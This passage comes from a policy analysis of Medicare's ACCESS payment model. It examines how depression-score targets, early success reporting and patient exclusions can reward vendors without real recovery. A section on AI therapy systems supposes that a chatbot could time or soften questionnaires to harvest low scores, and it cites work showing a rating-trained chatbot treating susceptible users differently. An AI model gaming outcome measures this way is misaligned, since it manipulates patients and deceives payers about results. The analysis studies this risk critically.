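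The second test concerns "substitute" care, CMS's term for new services from another provider that duplicate what it is already paying the vendor to do. At least 90% of the vendor's patients must go without such services. If fewer do, Medicare divides the actual share by 90% and pays that fraction, with a maximum reduction of 25%. A vendor with 1,000 behavioural patients and a success rate above 50% loses $160 for each patient beyond the hundredth who gets substitute care, until the reduction reaches 25%.

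This is a sensible protection against paying twice, but the behavioural list could give vendors a reason to discourage care that patients need. The original version included psychotherapy sessions. The February version removed them and added psychiatric diagnostic evaluations and the start of collaborative care, in which a psychiatrist advises a patient's primary care team. A patient whose depression is getting worse may need such an evaluation, but a therapy app that gently talked people out of seeing a psychiatrist would improve its result on this test. The 10% allowance leaves room for many referrals, and vendors must refer patients whose needs exceed what they offer, but an app can still discourage patients from seeking other care without refusing to refer them.

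Medicare applies only the larger of the two reductions, to avoid punishing a vendor twice, so a vendor often has no financial reason to care about the test with the smaller reduction. At 40% success, the outcome reduction is 20%. The substitute reduction doesn't exceed 20% until more than 280 of the 1,000 patients have had substitute care, so the first 280 cost the vendor nothing. Similarly, if 190 patients have had substitute care, the substitute reduction is 10%, and the vendor gains nothing by raising its success rate above 45%.

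### Who asks the questions, and when

The vendor administers the questionnaires on which its own payment depends, through a web portal, by phone or on paper, and must submit each score within 15 days of collecting it. It measures both the baseline and the final score, and benefits when the first is high and the second is low. A baseline of 10 instead of 9 can also put the patient in the $180 programme instead of the $90 one, though the patient's score must then fall to 5. Neither the request for applications nor the February paper limits how often the vendor may ask the questions before choosing a score to submit, and asking repeatedly will sometimes produce a low score by chance.

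The vendor also has about eight months, from day 185 to day 425, in which to submit final scores for a patient in the behavioural track. This window opens 180 days before the end of the 12-month period and closes 60 days after it. The musculoskeletal track also allows submission up to 180 days before the end, but the two cardio-kidney-metabolic tracks allow only 90. CMS calls an early submission "early success reporting" and states that later worsening "will not negate earlier success".

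A patient might start at 16, score 11 on day 190, and be back at 17 after a year. If the vendor reported the 11, and the anxiety score was also on target, the patient would still count as a success. The request for applications would have required vendors to submit final results at the end of the year, even for patients who had already reached their targets, so that Medicare could see whether the improvement had lasted. The February paper dropped that condition for payment.

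The change has some merit. A course of therapy may take three or four months, and a patient who recovered in the spring has little reason to answer a questionnaire the following winter. Counting such patients as failures would penalize vendors for treating them quickly. Vendors must also submit scores every quarter to continue billing after an early success, so Medicare will be able to see how many patients relapse. It can use those scores to monitor and audit vendors, and presumably to revise the rule. But a vendor would be paid the same for a treatment that works for six months as for a more expensive one that works for twelve.

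Blood pressure is harder to manipulate. Patients must use a validated upper-arm cuff that transmits time-stamped readings, and no one may enter them by hand. Each submission must average at least three readings, which reduces the effect of a single unusually low one, though the vendor may still be able to choose a favourable day within the reporting window. Weight has no such safeguards, as patients may report it from a home scale.

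### Patients who leave the calculation

ACCESS counts most patients who drop out as failures, whereas many studies of digital health products leave them out of the results. A patient counts as a failure if they stop responding, choose to leave after the first 90 days, or have final scores that arrive late. This gives the vendor a reason to keep in touch with patients who are doing badly. CMS says it set the threshold at only 50% partly to allow for patients who drop out.

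The calculation excludes patients who move outside the vendor's licensed area or become ineligible during the year. The second exclusion could matter a good deal for mental health.

The request for applications lists suicidal thoughts among the conditions that exclude a person from the behavioural track. CMS's *Application Programming Interface (API) Implementation and Data Submission Technical Office Hour* (2026), a presentation from March, explains how a vendor can remove an enrolled patient who no longer qualifies because their condition has changed. The vendor must supply a diagnosis code and a written explanation. CMS's technical documentation also requires the disqualifying diagnosis. Together, these rules imply that a patient who develops suicidal thoughts during treatment can be left out of the success rate instead of counting as a failure. CMS does not say this outright in these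 documents, and its system can hold a removal request for further review.

CMS has a safety reason to leave referred patients out of the calculation. A person with suicidal thoughts may need more than an app, and a vendor that expected to lose money by reporting them might not report them. The exclusion lets the vendor refer the patient without hurting its results. The vendor must also send an update to the patient's primary care doctor within 10 days of moving the patient to other care, if it can identify the doctor and the patient agrees.

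The success rate could miss the worst harm a mental health product can do. If a chatbot made 2% of its patients suicidal, those patients could be removed from the rate that determines its payment, and the remaining patients might look well. The vendor would often be the first to know, because the PHQ-9 asks about suicidal thoughts. Medicare would still have the diagnosis codes, and a sudden cluster of removals at one vendor ought to attract attention, but only if someone checks for it.

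Later guidance has left the rule in place. In its March 4 *Financial Structure and Clinical Performance Webinar* (2026), CMS repeated that ineligible patients are removed from the calculation and promised another paper on scoring and exclusions. The billing guidelines that followed eliminated a 5% discount for patients in more than one track but kept the two reductions.

### The safeguards

To guard against cheating, Medicare can audit vendors at random or because their data look unusual, demand device logs, and take back money if a vendor cannot show where a value came from. Vendors may not change the wording, answer options, order or layout of questionnaires. Their software may not fill in a default answer or advance to the next screen automatically, and Medicare will ask for screenshots of what patients see.

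These rules stop vendors from using some of the easiest ways to manipulate scores, such as softening a question about hopelessness or putting "not at all" where a tired patient is most likely to tap. But the rules don't apply to the conversation before the questionnaire, so a chatbot could still give the PHQ-9 after a breathing exercise or just after reminding the patient of their progress. CMS has said it will issue more guidance on each questionnaire, which could address this. Audits are also better at finding invented scores than well-timed ones, because the records behind a well-timed score are genuine.

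Overtreatment is another danger, particularly with blood pressure, where a vendor could reach its target by prescribing too much. The payment measure doesn't account for this harm, but CMS says it will monitor insurance claims and clinical data for excessive treatment and may remove participants that persist in it.

Medicare also plans to publish each vendor's results in a public directory, adjusted for how ill its patients were at the start. The directory may be the best incentive for a vendor that has already passed 50% to keep improving, because patients and referring doctors could prefer a vendor with 70% success to one with 51%. But the directory will use the same data as the payments, so a vendor that has learned to get low scores from patients who are still depressed will look good there too.

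The strongest safeguard is the randomized evaluation. In the model's first year, Medicare assigns about one in ten eligible applicants to a control group. They keep their usual benefits but cannot join the track they applied for for 12 months. Because assignment is random, later differences between the groups are good evidence of ACCESS's effects. CMS plans to compare spending, use of services, quality of care and patients' outcomes, using claims, surveys and other sources.

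This design can measure the effect of the whole programme much more precisely than the effect of any one vendor. With 100,000 treated patients, about 11,000 controls and outcomes for everyone, the evaluators could estimate a difference in success rates to within about 1 percentage point. A single vendor with 1,000 patients would have about 111 controls, and the margin of error would be about 10 points. An increase in that vendor's success rate from 40% to 48% might be indistinguishable from no effect. The controls will also lack the starting scores that vendors submit, because vendors only have to submit them after a patient joins. The evaluators would have to get comparable scores some other way.

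More importantly, the evaluation doesn't affect what a vendor earns. The formula compares patients with their own earlier scores, not with the control group. If a patient's family doctor prescribes an antidepressant and it works, the vendor gets credit for the improvement. If half of a vendor's patients would have met their targets without any help, the vendor can collect full payment without making any difference. Medicare may discover after a few years that the programme as a whole achieved little, but it will already have paid the vendors. It may also reduce or end the randomization in later years.

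### Who joined, and what comes next

By April 23, 2026, CMS (2026) had published a list of accepted applicants that ranged from small medical practices to companies affiliated with Aledade, which works with primary care practices across the country. Accepted applicants would not necessarily take part. DistilINFO, a news aggregator, counted 150 selected organizations, of which 85 were in the behavioural track and 17 of those were in no other track. The 17 included the meditation and therapy company Headspace, the therapy network Headway, Limbic Care, and April Health by Wysa. Wysa is known for its mental health chatbot, and Limbic also builds AI for mental health care, so AI that delivers care could reach Medicare patients through this track.

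Low payment seems to be the main objection among organizations with doubts. Becker's Behavioral Health's *‘The economics just don’t work’*, published after the launch, reported criticism that the payments are too small for providers responsible for patients' outcomes. One person quoted said that many organizations would like to provide this sort of care but need better reimbursement to invest in it. Providers have an interest in higher fees, but $15 a month doesn't cover regular sessions with a therapist.

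If organizations that rely on human staff stay out for this reason, those that remain will tend to have the cheapest software. Some may be very good, but these vendors can also most cheaply test a hundred different moments for asking patients about their mood. Raising the price would bring in more providers but also increase the $288.

Medicare is expanding the model before it has any outcome data. New groups of participants can start every quarter from January 2027. According to CMS's *ACCESS for Primary Care Providers and Referring Clinicians*, the model will add tracks on April 1, 2027 for heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, substance use disorder and quitting tobacco, as well as follow-on care for chronic pain. Substance use disorder will be an especially hard test if payment depends on patients' reports of their own drug use.

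CMS has also made the model easy to copy. It offers other payers standard billing codes, a sample contract and the computer code for calculating the reductions. Medicare Advantage plans can adopt a similar arrangement without special permission, and CMS says that states can let private Medicaid plans do so under existing rules. PHTI reported that many private plans have already pledged to follow. Shared measures would spare vendors from meeting different contract terms for every insurer. They would also make any way of gaming the Medicare formula far more valuable, because it would work on other payers' formulas too.

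The model's timetable does not allow for any results yet. The first patients joined in July 2026, so vendors can report final depression scores in January 2027 at the earliest. The first full care periods end in July 2027, and vendors have 60 days after that to submit their data. The current targets expire that December, so CMS will probably have to write the rules for 2028 with only a few months of final scores.

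## Symptom scores: how a depression score can fall without recovery

When ACCESS vendors report their first final depression scores in 2027, many patients will score lower than they did at the start. Some will have recovered because of the service. Some would have recovered without it, and others will be as depressed as before but will have filled in the form in a good week. Medicare pays the same for all of them, so it matters how often a score falls for reasons unrelated to the treatment.

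### Recovery without the service

Depression usually comes in episodes, and many end without treatment. In a 2013 review, Whiteford and colleagues estimated that 23% of people with untreated major depression recover within three months and 53% within a year. *Benefits of group compassion-focused therapy for treatment-resistant depression* cites a lower estimate from another review, 12.5% within 12 weeks. Even if the lower figure is right, natural recovery could account for many successes in ACCESS, which gives patients a year to improve.

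People also tend to seek help when they feel worse than usual. In *Not just spontaneous remission*, Huhn, Hentati Isacsson and colleagues (2026) simulated patients whose symptoms drifted around a personal average and who sought care when their symptoms were well above it. If 98% of the excess over that average remains from one day to the next, which they considered realistic, about 56% remains after 29 days and almost none after six months.

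Real patients did not follow this pattern closely. Huhn and colleagues studied 8,744 adults who had referred themselves to an internet psychiatry clinic in Stockholm. Average symptom scores fell between the online referral form and the first day of treatment, but only slightly more among people who waited longer. Much of the fall therefore seems to happen almost at once. It could come from the relief of being assessed, or from how people answer a questionnaire the first time.

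The comparison groups in randomized trials capture all these effects together. *A Digital Depression Treatment Program for Adults Treated in Primary Care* (Dahne, Wahlquist and colleagues, 2025) tested Moodivate, a self-guided app that prompts people to plan rewarding activities. The 649 participants were adults with a PHQ-9 score of at least 10, which is also the ACCESS entry threshold for depression. One group got the app, another got a version that let their doctors see how they used it, and the third got only usual care. The main outcome was the score on the Beck Depression Inventory (BDI-II), a longer questionnaire scored from 0 to 63.

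After 12 weeks, scores had fallen by 10.3 points with the app, 9.9 points with the linked version and 5.9 points with usual care. A payer that compared patients only with their own earlier scores would credit the app with about 10 points, although it reduced scores by only about 4 points more than usual care did. According to Psychiatric News (2025), the researchers set the questionnaire dates in advance, weekly for eight weeks and then at week 12, so nobody could pick a favourable day for any group.

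Usual care in this trial often included medication. *Digital intervention helped improve depression outcomes in primary care* (I.M. Matters, 2025) reported that 81% of participants were already taking medication for their mental health. But they had been taking it for more than four years on average, so new prescriptions probably explain only a small part of the drop.

Shaughnessy (2026), in *Phone-Based App Reduced Symptoms and Induced Remission in Depressed Patients*, reports clinically significant improvement, which the trial defined as a fall of at least 10 points, in 51% of patients with usual care and 58% to 62% of those with the app. These percentages imply odds ratios of about 1.3 to 1.6, well below the trial's published odds ratios of 2.5 to 3.0. The two sets of figures may come from different statistical analyses of the same data.

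If the percentages are right, a vendor whose patients did no better than those in usual care would have passed a 50% threshold based on the trial's criterion. It might not pass Medicare's threshold, because ACCESS uses different questionnaires, adds an anxiety target and counts missing final scores as failures.

A stricter criterion gives a much lower base rate. In *Does baseline severity interact with the effects of psychotherapy for depression?*, Cuijpers, Harrer and colleagues (2026) pooled 387 randomized trials with 47,315 patients. They counted patients as responders only if their symptoms fell by half, and counted everyone who dropped out as a non-responder. In the control groups, 19% of patients responded, compared with 39% in therapy, so about half of the responders in therapy would probably have responded anyway. The control rate stayed between 17% and 21% whether a trial's patients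 were mildly or severely depressed on average.

Medicare's five-point fall is easier to reach than a 50% fall for anyone who starts above 10. A patient who starts at 20 needs to lose 5 points under Medicare's rule and 10 under the 50% rule. *Feasibility and Preliminary Efficacy of Digital Interventions for Depressive Symptoms* (2023) used the five-point criterion with the PHQ-8, which omits the PHQ-9's question on suicidal thoughts. Of 39 working adults in its control group who started above 9, 8% had improved by 5 points at the first follow-up and 21% at the second, though the group is too small for these figures to be reliable.

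Improvement rates among people who get little or no treatment also vary widely in other trials. In the Brazilian trial in *Self-help mobile messaging intervention for depression among older adults in resource-limited settings* (2024), everyone started at 10 or more on the PHQ-9. After three months, 32% of people who had received a single message scored below 10, compared with 42% of those who had received a six-week programme. In *Efficacy of a Self-Guided Transdiagnostic Intervention for Adults With Anxiety and Depression* (2025), only one of 84 people on a waiting list had a 50% fall in depression symptoms. A payer therefore can't subtract a standard allowance for natural recovery from a vendor's results.

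### Regression to the mean and measurement error

The average score in a group like the ones above would fall even if nobody's depression changed, an effect called regression to the mean. A questionnaire score is the person's true level plus some error, which can come from a bad night before the test or a hasty reading of one item. A programme that admits people who score at least 10 will admit some whose true level is 8 but who scored high that day, and turn away others whose true level is 12 but who scored 9. The people it admits therefore have true levels somewhat below their recorded scores, on average. At the next reading, their errors are as likely to be low as high, so the group's average drops.

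The size of the drop depends on how reliable the questionnaire is. *Charting the course of depression care* (2025) pooled eight studies in which 1,208 people filled in the PHQ-9 twice, and arrived at a test-retest reliability of 0.82, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. If scores in a group have a standard deviation of 5 points, the typical error of one reading is

5 × √(1 − 0.82) ≈ 2.1 points.

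This is only a rough figure, since the eight studies disagreed widely and the error grows with the spread of scores in the group.

The same reliability gives the expected size of the regression. Suppose the people a vendor screens score 6 on average. Someone who scores s will, if nothing changes, score on average

6 + 0.82 × (s − 6)

the next time. A person who scored 13 can expect about 11.7, and one who scored 20 about 17.5. Falls of 1.3 and 2.5 points are well short of Medicare's target, but they reduce the amount of real improvement or good luck needed to reach it.

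Measurement error also explains why the English health service requires a larger change than Medicare does. If each reading has an error of 2.1 points, two readings of an unchanged patient will differ by chance with a standard deviation of about 3 points. The usual cutoff for calling a difference unlikely to be chance is 1.96 standard deviations, or 5.9 points. The English therapy service therefore treats a fall of at least 6 points as reliable, as *The Effectiveness of Mindfulness-Based Cognitive Therapy (MBCT) in Real-World Healthcare Services* explains. With this much error, about 5% of unselected, unchanged patients would show a fall of 5 points or more by chance alone, and about 2% would show a fall of 6 or more.

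Löwe and colleagues proposed the five-point criterion as a sign of clinically significant change, according to *Long-Term Outcomes of a Therapist-Supported, Smartphone-Based Intervention for Elevated Symptoms of Depression*. The questionnaire's developers had used a stricter test, which required the score to fall by 50% and end below 10. A patient whose score falls from 20 to 15 counts as a success for Medicare but would fail the stricter test.

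Besides containing random error, first answers tend to run high. *Intensive, Repeated Self-Report Measures* (2026) reviews evidence that people report more negative feelings early in a study than later, with no apparent reason for the change. Huhn and colleagues discuss the possibility that some patients also emphasize their symptoms at intake because they think they need a high score to get help.

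Depression scores drift down even in people who say that nothing has changed. *How much change is enough?* (Kounali, Button and colleagues, 2022) followed 400 patients in British general practices, who filled in the PHQ-9 four times at two-week intervals. The researchers provided no treatment. Scores fell even among patients who said they felt "about the same", though by less than among those who felt better. *Minimal clinically important difference on the Beck Depression Inventory* (2015) analysed three treatment studies and found that BDI-II scores fell by 4.4 to 6.4 points among patients who felt the same. Scores in the usual-care group of the Moodivate trial fell by a similar amount.

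### The best of several readings

A vendor that can choose which reading to report can make money from ordinary measurement error. A patient whose true score stays at 11 all year could plausibly score 13 at intake, since the measurement error has a standard deviation of 2 points. A five-point fall would then require a later reading of 8 or lower, which is 3 points, or 1.5 standard deviations, below the true score.

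If errors follow the usual bell curve, a single reading does this about 7% of the time. With several readings, the chance that at least one of them qualifies is

1 − (1 − 0.067)ⁿ,

where n is the number of readings. It comes to 34% for six readings and 56% for twelve. The patient has not improved at all.

| Later readings | Unrelated errors | Half of the error variance shared | Unrelated errors, intake score correct at 11 |
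|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 7% | 0.6% |
| 6 | 34% | 23% | 4% |
| 12 | 56% | 33% | 7% |

The last column shows how much the result depends on the intake score being high by chance. If the patient had scored 11 at the start, twelve attempts would produce a false success only about 7% of the time. Repeated readings and a high baseline together produce far more false successes than either does alone, and every programme with an entry cut-off will admit some patients whose baseline is high by chance.

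The formula assumes that the errors are independent, so a patient whose score is too high this month is no more likely to have one that is too high next month. This assumption overstates a vendor's chance of getting a low score by repeating the test. Some people habitually choose the more severe of two answers, so their readings will all run high. Others remember what they put last time. The PHQ-9 also asks about the previous two weeks, so readings a few days apart cover mostly the same days. If half of the error variance is common to all of a patient's later readings, the chance of a false success drops to 23% for six readings and 33% for twelve, which is still several times the chance with one.

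ACCESS accepts final depression scores over about 240 days, which is long enough for 17 readings covering separate two-week periods. Rounding to whole points could also raise the figures, because a patient who would score 8.4 on a finer scale may get an 8. If everything below 8.5 counts, a single reading has about an 11% chance of counting.

Medicare's rule that scores must arrive within 15 days prevents a vendor from saving a year of readings and submitting the lowest. But the vendor can stop at the first score that meets the target, because later worsening does not cancel an early success. It is then as likely to meet the target as if it could submit the lowest score from the whole series.

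Suppose a vendor's software has no effect, and the vendor has 1,000 first-year patients exactly like this one. All of them have met the anxiety target. With one final reading per patient, the vendor has about 67 successes and earns the minimum, $72,000. With up to six readings, it has about 340 successes and earns about $98,000. With up to twelve, it passes the 50% threshold and earns the full $144,000. No real vendor has such uniform patients, and a vendor whose patients entered with accurate scores would gain far less.

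Frequent measurement is not suspicious in itself, because a clinician ought to ask about symptoms often to find out whether a treatment works. A vendor that submits the score from a date fixed in advance gets no advantage from the other eleven scores.

### Missing answers and answers meant to please

People who feel no better are often the first to stop using an app, so the final scores come disproportionately from those who improved. *Preliminary Evaluation of the Engagement and Effectiveness of a Mental Health Chatbot* (2020) is an early example. Among the 1,243 people who completed the first phase of the chatbot's depression programme, the average PHQ-9 score fell from 15.9 to 10.4, and 45% improved reliably. These people were only 34% of those who could have completed the phase. If none of the others improved, the rate for the whole group was about 15%. Some of them surely did, so the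 true rate is probably between 15% and 45%, though it could be higher.

ACCESS avoids most of this problem because it counts dropouts as failures. But a patient who answers only because an app sent eight requests may not answer carefully.

Patients may also report improvement to please someone who has been kind to them. Huhn and colleagues mention gratitude for treatment as one influence on self-ratings, but they did not measure it. Some evidence suggests that software could reduce the problem. In a 2014 experiment by Lucas and colleagues, people who believed that a computer alone was interviewing them were less afraid of disclosing things about themselves than people who believed that a human was controlling it. This finding may not apply to a chatbot that a patient has confided in every night for six months, because the patient might well believe that it has feelings and want to avoid hurting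 them.

### When the same system treats the patient and asks the questions

In a traditional clinic, patients usually fill in the form when they have an appointment. The therapist may influence the answers, but has perhaps twenty other patients that week and little idea which day would produce the lowest score. An AI system that delivers care may talk to the patient every day. It can talk to the patient just before the questionnaire, and it has a record of how the patient's mood has varied with sleep, work and the time of day.

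A small influence on each answer makes repeated measurement much more profitable. Suppose a pleasant conversation beforehand lowers the example patient's average reading from 11 to 10. If the errors are independent, the chance of a false success rises from 7% to 16% with one reading and from 34% to 65% with six.

A system can also get a false success by timing one questionnaire well instead of repeating it. Suppose the system can predict the error in a patient's next score from recent messages, with a correlation of 0.5 between prediction and error. If it considers 17 separate fortnights and gives the questionnaire only in the one where it expects the error to lower the score most, it will get a false success about 25% of the time. An auditor who counted questionnaires would find nothing wrong, because there would be only one final reading.

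Researchers have measured the PHQ-9's error, the improvement in untreated groups and the fall in scores among people who feel the same. Williams and colleagues showed, with simulated users, that a chatbot trained on ratings can learn to treat susceptible users differently. These findings suggest, but do not show, that a therapy system would learn to choose when to give the PHQ-9. The one-point effect of a pleasant conversation and the 0.5 correlation are assumptions, and the real values could be close to zero. A vendor or a payer could test these assumptions cheaply by having the app give the questionnaire before the conversation to a random half of its patients and after it to the rest.

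### England's experience with session-by-session scores

England has used these questionnaires to run a large therapy service for longer than any other country. NHS Talking Therapies, which began in 2008 as Improving Access to Psychological Therapies (IAPT), offers free treatment for depression and anxiety and receives more than a million referrals a year. Patients fill in the PHQ-9 and an anxiety questionnaire, usually the GAD-7, at nearly every session.

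The service counts a patient as recovered if at least one score started at or above its cut-off (10 on the PHQ-9, 8 on the GAD-7) and both ended below. A patient with little anxiety whose PHQ-9 score falls from 10 to 9 therefore counts as recovered. A second measure, reliable recovery, excludes such cases. For depression, it requires a fall of at least 6 points and a final score below 10, as *Associations between psychological therapy outcomes for depression and incidence of dementia* describes. For years the national target was a 50% recovery rate. In 2024 the NHS moved to targets of 48% for reliable recovery and 67% for reliable improvement.

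From April 2018, England's payment rules for 2017 to 2019 required local health authorities to tie part of each provider's income to outcomes. These included recovery, improvement, waiting times, patients' satisfaction, and access for groups that the service had tended to miss. A provider that lowered its patients' symptom scores would have improved on only some of these outcomes.

The most serious criticism is that the scores exaggerate recovery. In 2018, Michael Scott, a British psychologist, reported on 90 people who had been through the service. He had assessed them with a standard diagnostic interview and concluded that only about 9% had recovered from their disorder. But he had met them as an expert witness in personal injury cases, and people suing over an injury may be unusually ill or have reasons not to appear well. His figure can't be generalized to the whole service, but an interview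 by someone whose income doesn't depend on the result is a sound way to check a questionnaire.

Other critics object to the recovery rate's denominator, which includes only people who attended at least two treatment sessions. The many who leave earlier therefore do not count against the service. Some staff have also reported pressure to improve the figures.

David Clark, a psychologist who helped found the programme, has responded mainly by pointing to how complete its data are. Patients report their symptoms at every session, so about 98% of those who have a course of treatment also have a final score, even if they leave without warning. Services that collect scores only at the beginning and end miss many more people, and Clark's early work on the programme found that those people tend to have improved less. The NHS also publishes results for each local service, so the public can at least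 see a suspicious figure.

This is a good answer to the charge that the service loses track of patients who don't improve, at least among those who attend two or more sessions. But the recovery rate has no comparison group, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from regression to the mean or natural recovery. The national rate rose from the low forties to just over 50% by 2018. Therapy could have improved, or services could have become better at ending treatment after a good week, and the published rate can't distinguish between these explanations.

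Collecting many scores helps outsiders only if they have access to them. *The Relationship Between Therapist Effects and Therapy Delivery Factors* used data from a therapy service that had recorded the PHQ-9 at every session but could supply only the first and last scores. The researchers therefore couldn't analyse how patients had changed along the way. Nobody could tell from two scores whether a patient's score had fallen steadily or was low only at the last session.

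### The case for symptom scores

None of this makes the PHQ-9 a poor questionnaire. Depression has no blood test, and patients know things about their own mood that nobody else can observe. In the study by Kounali and colleagues, the PHQ-9 agreed well with a longer computerized assessment of symptoms (correlation 0.78). Among patients with moderate symptoms who said they felt better, PHQ-9 scores had fallen by 21% on average.

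Kounali and colleagues also found that a fall of about 2 points best separated patients who felt better from those who felt the same. Medicare's target is a fall of 5, so most patients who reach it on a single scheduled reading, and whose intake score was roughly accurate, will have improved noticeably. In *Effective dose 50 method as the minimal clinically important difference*, Bauer-Staeb, Kounali and colleagues (2021) used data from two trials with 1,122 participants to estimate how much change on the PHQ-9 and GAD-7 gives a patient an even chance of reporting improvement. They let the estimate vary with how ill the patient was at first, and a payer could do the same with its targets instead of applying one number to everybody.

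The questionnaire is less sensitive to improvement in patients with mild symptoms. In Kounali's study, among patients with few symptoms who felt better, only 35% had scores that improved by more than the two-point threshold. *Development and validation of the Maudsley Modified Patient Health Questionnaire (MM-PHQ-9)* notes that the PHQ-9's designers meant it for screening and diagnosis, not for tracking the effects of antidepressants. Poor sensitivity can also put an honest vendor at a disadvantage, since some of its patients will get better without a matching fall in their scores.

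Tracking scores may also improve treatment, by showing a clinician that a drug or a course of therapy isn't working. The trial evidence is mixed. Guo and colleagues (2015) randomly assigned 120 Chinese outpatients with major depression to ordinary care or to care in which psychiatrists adjusted medication according to regular symptom scores. Remission was 74% with the scores and 29% without. Kendrick and colleagues (2024), who tested PHQ-9 monitoring with 529 patients in British general practices, found no difference in depression after 12 weeks. The Chinese psychiatrists had a protocol for responding to bad scores, which may explain why the scores helped there.

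An AI system could follow such a protocol without fail and act on a bad score the same day. It would therefore have a legitimate reason to collect frequent scores, which also make it easy to find a low one.

### What trials of AI therapy compared

*Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz et al., 2025) is the best-known trial of generative AI therapy. It compared Therabot, a chatbot developed at Dartmouth College, with a waiting list in 210 adults who had symptoms of depression or anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. It measured depression with the PHQ-9 and anxiety with a questionnaire other than the GAD-7.

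Among participants with depression, PHQ-9 scores fell by an average of 6.1 points after four weeks with Therabot and 2.6 points on the waiting list. After eight weeks, they had fallen by 7.9 and 4.2 points. The average drop on the waiting list was therefore most of Medicare's five-point target, even without the chatbot. Therabot's advantage of about 3.5 points is still substantial, and larger than the change that Kounali's patients could usually notice.

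Comparing a treatment with a waiting list probably exaggerates the treatment's benefit, however. *The overestimation of the effect sizes of psychotherapies for depression* (Cuijpers, Miguel and colleagues, 2024) compared trials of human-supported therapy that used waiting lists with trials that used usual care. The apparent benefit was 0.95 standard deviations against a waiting list and 0.63 against usual care. Most of the difference arose because people on waiting lists improved less than people in usual care. They may have put off other help while they waited for the promised treatment.

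Medicare patients in ACCESS keep their usual care, so a comparison with usual care would better measure the benefit the programme pays for. Such comparisons are scarce. In *Public availability of evidence-based mental health apps* (2026), a review of self-guided apps, 58% of the studies used only a waiting list or a similar group that got nothing as the comparison.

Whether a product seems to work can depend on what it is compared with. In *Coach-Facilitated Web-Based Therapy Compared With Information About Web-Based Resources* (2020), patients who got web-based therapy with a coach improved by 3.6 points on the PHQ-9 over 12 weeks, and patients who only received information about web resources improved by 3.1. With about 47 people in each group, the trial could have missed a modest benefit. But a before-and-after report on the coached group would have shown a 3.6-point gain, with nothing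 to suggest that most of it would have happened anyway.

Several recent AI products have only before-and-after results. Slingshot's pilot of its therapy chatbot, by Hull and colleagues, had no control group. *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot* (2026) also analyses changes in users' symptoms over two weeks without comparing them with untreated people. The predicted improvement in depression was 0.29 standard deviations for users who started at 10 on the PHQ-8 and 1.12 for those who started at 17.5. Regression to the mean would produce this pattern even if the chatbot had no effect, though the chatbot may help the sickest users most.

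## Engagement: paying for use of the service

A payer that distrusts symptom scores can instead pay for use of the service, measured by log-ins and completed sessions. These measures don't depend on how a patient feels on the day of a questionnaire, and the payer can find out within days, at little cost, whether patients have opened an app.

Payers have good reason to want to know whether people use a service. In a 2019 study of 93 mental health apps, Baumel and colleagues found that for the median app, only about 3% of users opened it on the 30th day after installing it. Anyone could download these apps, and patients who get one through a clinic probably persist longer. Still, an employer that paid for every employee with an account would be paying mostly for people who weren't using the service.

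One remedy is a monthly fee for each active member. Suppose the fee is $30 and "active" means opening the app at least once in the month. If a notification on the last day gets 200 idle members to open the app, the vendor earns $6,000, even if they all close it a second later.

Medicare uses a more elaborate version for remote patient monitoring, in which a device sends a patient's readings, such as blood pressure, to a medical practice. The practice bills separately for the device and for the time its staff spend managing treatment, and the patient has to supply readings on a minimum number of days. In its ACCESS documents, CMS criticizes fees for specific activities as a poor fit for continuous remote care, but it still pays them outside the model.

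### The sixteenth day

Medicare began to pay widely for remote monitoring in 2019. CMS's *Telehealth & Remote Monitoring* (2025) divides the service into teaching the patient to use the device, supplying the device, and managing treatment with the data. Until the end of 2025, a practice could bill for the device only if the patient sent readings on at least 16 days out of 30. The law firm Foley & Lardner points out that a practice got nothing if the patient sent readings on only 15 days. The rule also covered monitoring of cognitive behavioural therapy, where the data can be patients' own reports.

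The threshold had a clinical purpose. Too few readings may leave a provider without enough data to make treatment decisions, according to *Additional Oversight of Remote Patient Monitoring in Medicare Is Needed* (2024), a report by the inspector general's office of the US health department (HHS OIG). But readings become more useful gradually, whereas the payment jumped from zero to the full amount on the sixteenth day of readings.

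Suppose the device payment is $47 and 25 of the 30 days have passed. On each of the five remaining days, a patient has a 50% chance of taking a reading without reminders and a 70% chance with them.

| Days with a reading so far | Chance of payment without reminders | Chance with reminders | Value of reminders to the practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 or fewer | 0% | 0% | $0 |
| 11 | 3% | 17% | $6 |
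| 12 | 19% | 53% | $16 |
| 13 | 50% | 84% | $16 |
| 14 | 81% | 97% | $7 |
| 15 | 97% | Over 99% | $1 |
| 16 or more | 100% | 100% | $0 |

The device payment gives the practice a financial reason to remind patients with 12 or 13 readings, however healthy they are, because they can still reach 16. It gives no reason to remind a patient with 10 readings, because five more would still leave the total below 16. That patient may have stopped measuring because of a fall or a bad spell of depression, and may need a call more than anyone else. The payment also gives no reason to call a patient who already has 16 readings, even if the last three were dangerously high.

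A 20-point effect may be an overestimate. Bidargaddi and colleagues (2018) randomly varied whether 1,255 users of a health app got a notification, and found that it made them only about 4% more likely to use the app in the next 24 hours. Even if reminders raised the daily chance only from 50% to 52%, they would be worth about $1.76 for a patient with 13 readings, and an automated text costs a few cents.

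Medicare relaxed the rule in January 2026. Noridian's *Remote Physiologic Monitoring (RPM)*, guidance from a company that processes Medicare claims, describes a new code for 2 to 15 days of readings and another for the first 10 minutes of treatment management, which previously had to last 20 minutes to be billed. According to UTHealth Houston's *Remote Patient Monitoring (RPM)*, the old thresholds did not fit short episodes such as the 10 to 14 days after a patient leaves hospital. This was a defect, because a practice could monitor a patient closely through that risky period and not be paid for the device.

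The new code has changed the payment threshold, though. Vivo Care's *CMS 2026 Final Rule* (2025), a monitoring company's guide to the changes, lists the payment as about $47 for either 2 to 15 days of readings or 16 to 30. At those rates, the practice earns the full device payment on day 2, and the other 28 days add nothing to it. Reminders now bring in the most money when they go to patients who have sent one reading or none. This is arguably a better incentive, because some of these patients have dropped out and someone should find out why, but two readings are not much evidence for changing a dose.

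The treatment management codes are based on the time that clinicians and their staff spend, so if AI software cut a review from 20 minutes to 5, the practice would lose the fee even if the decision was just as good.

### What the monitoring money bought

Medicare's payments for remote monitoring rose from $15 million in 2019 to $311 million in 2022. By 2024 they had reached $536 million for nearly a million patients, according to HHS OIG's *Billing for Remote Patient Monitoring in Medicare* (2025). Part of the early growth came from longer monitoring. Between 2019 and 2022, the average duration rose from less than three months to more than five, and the average payment per patient doubled to $545. Long monitoring may be right for a chronic disease, but Medicare doesn't limit how long it can last, and a practice can keep billing after the readings have stopped affecting treatment.

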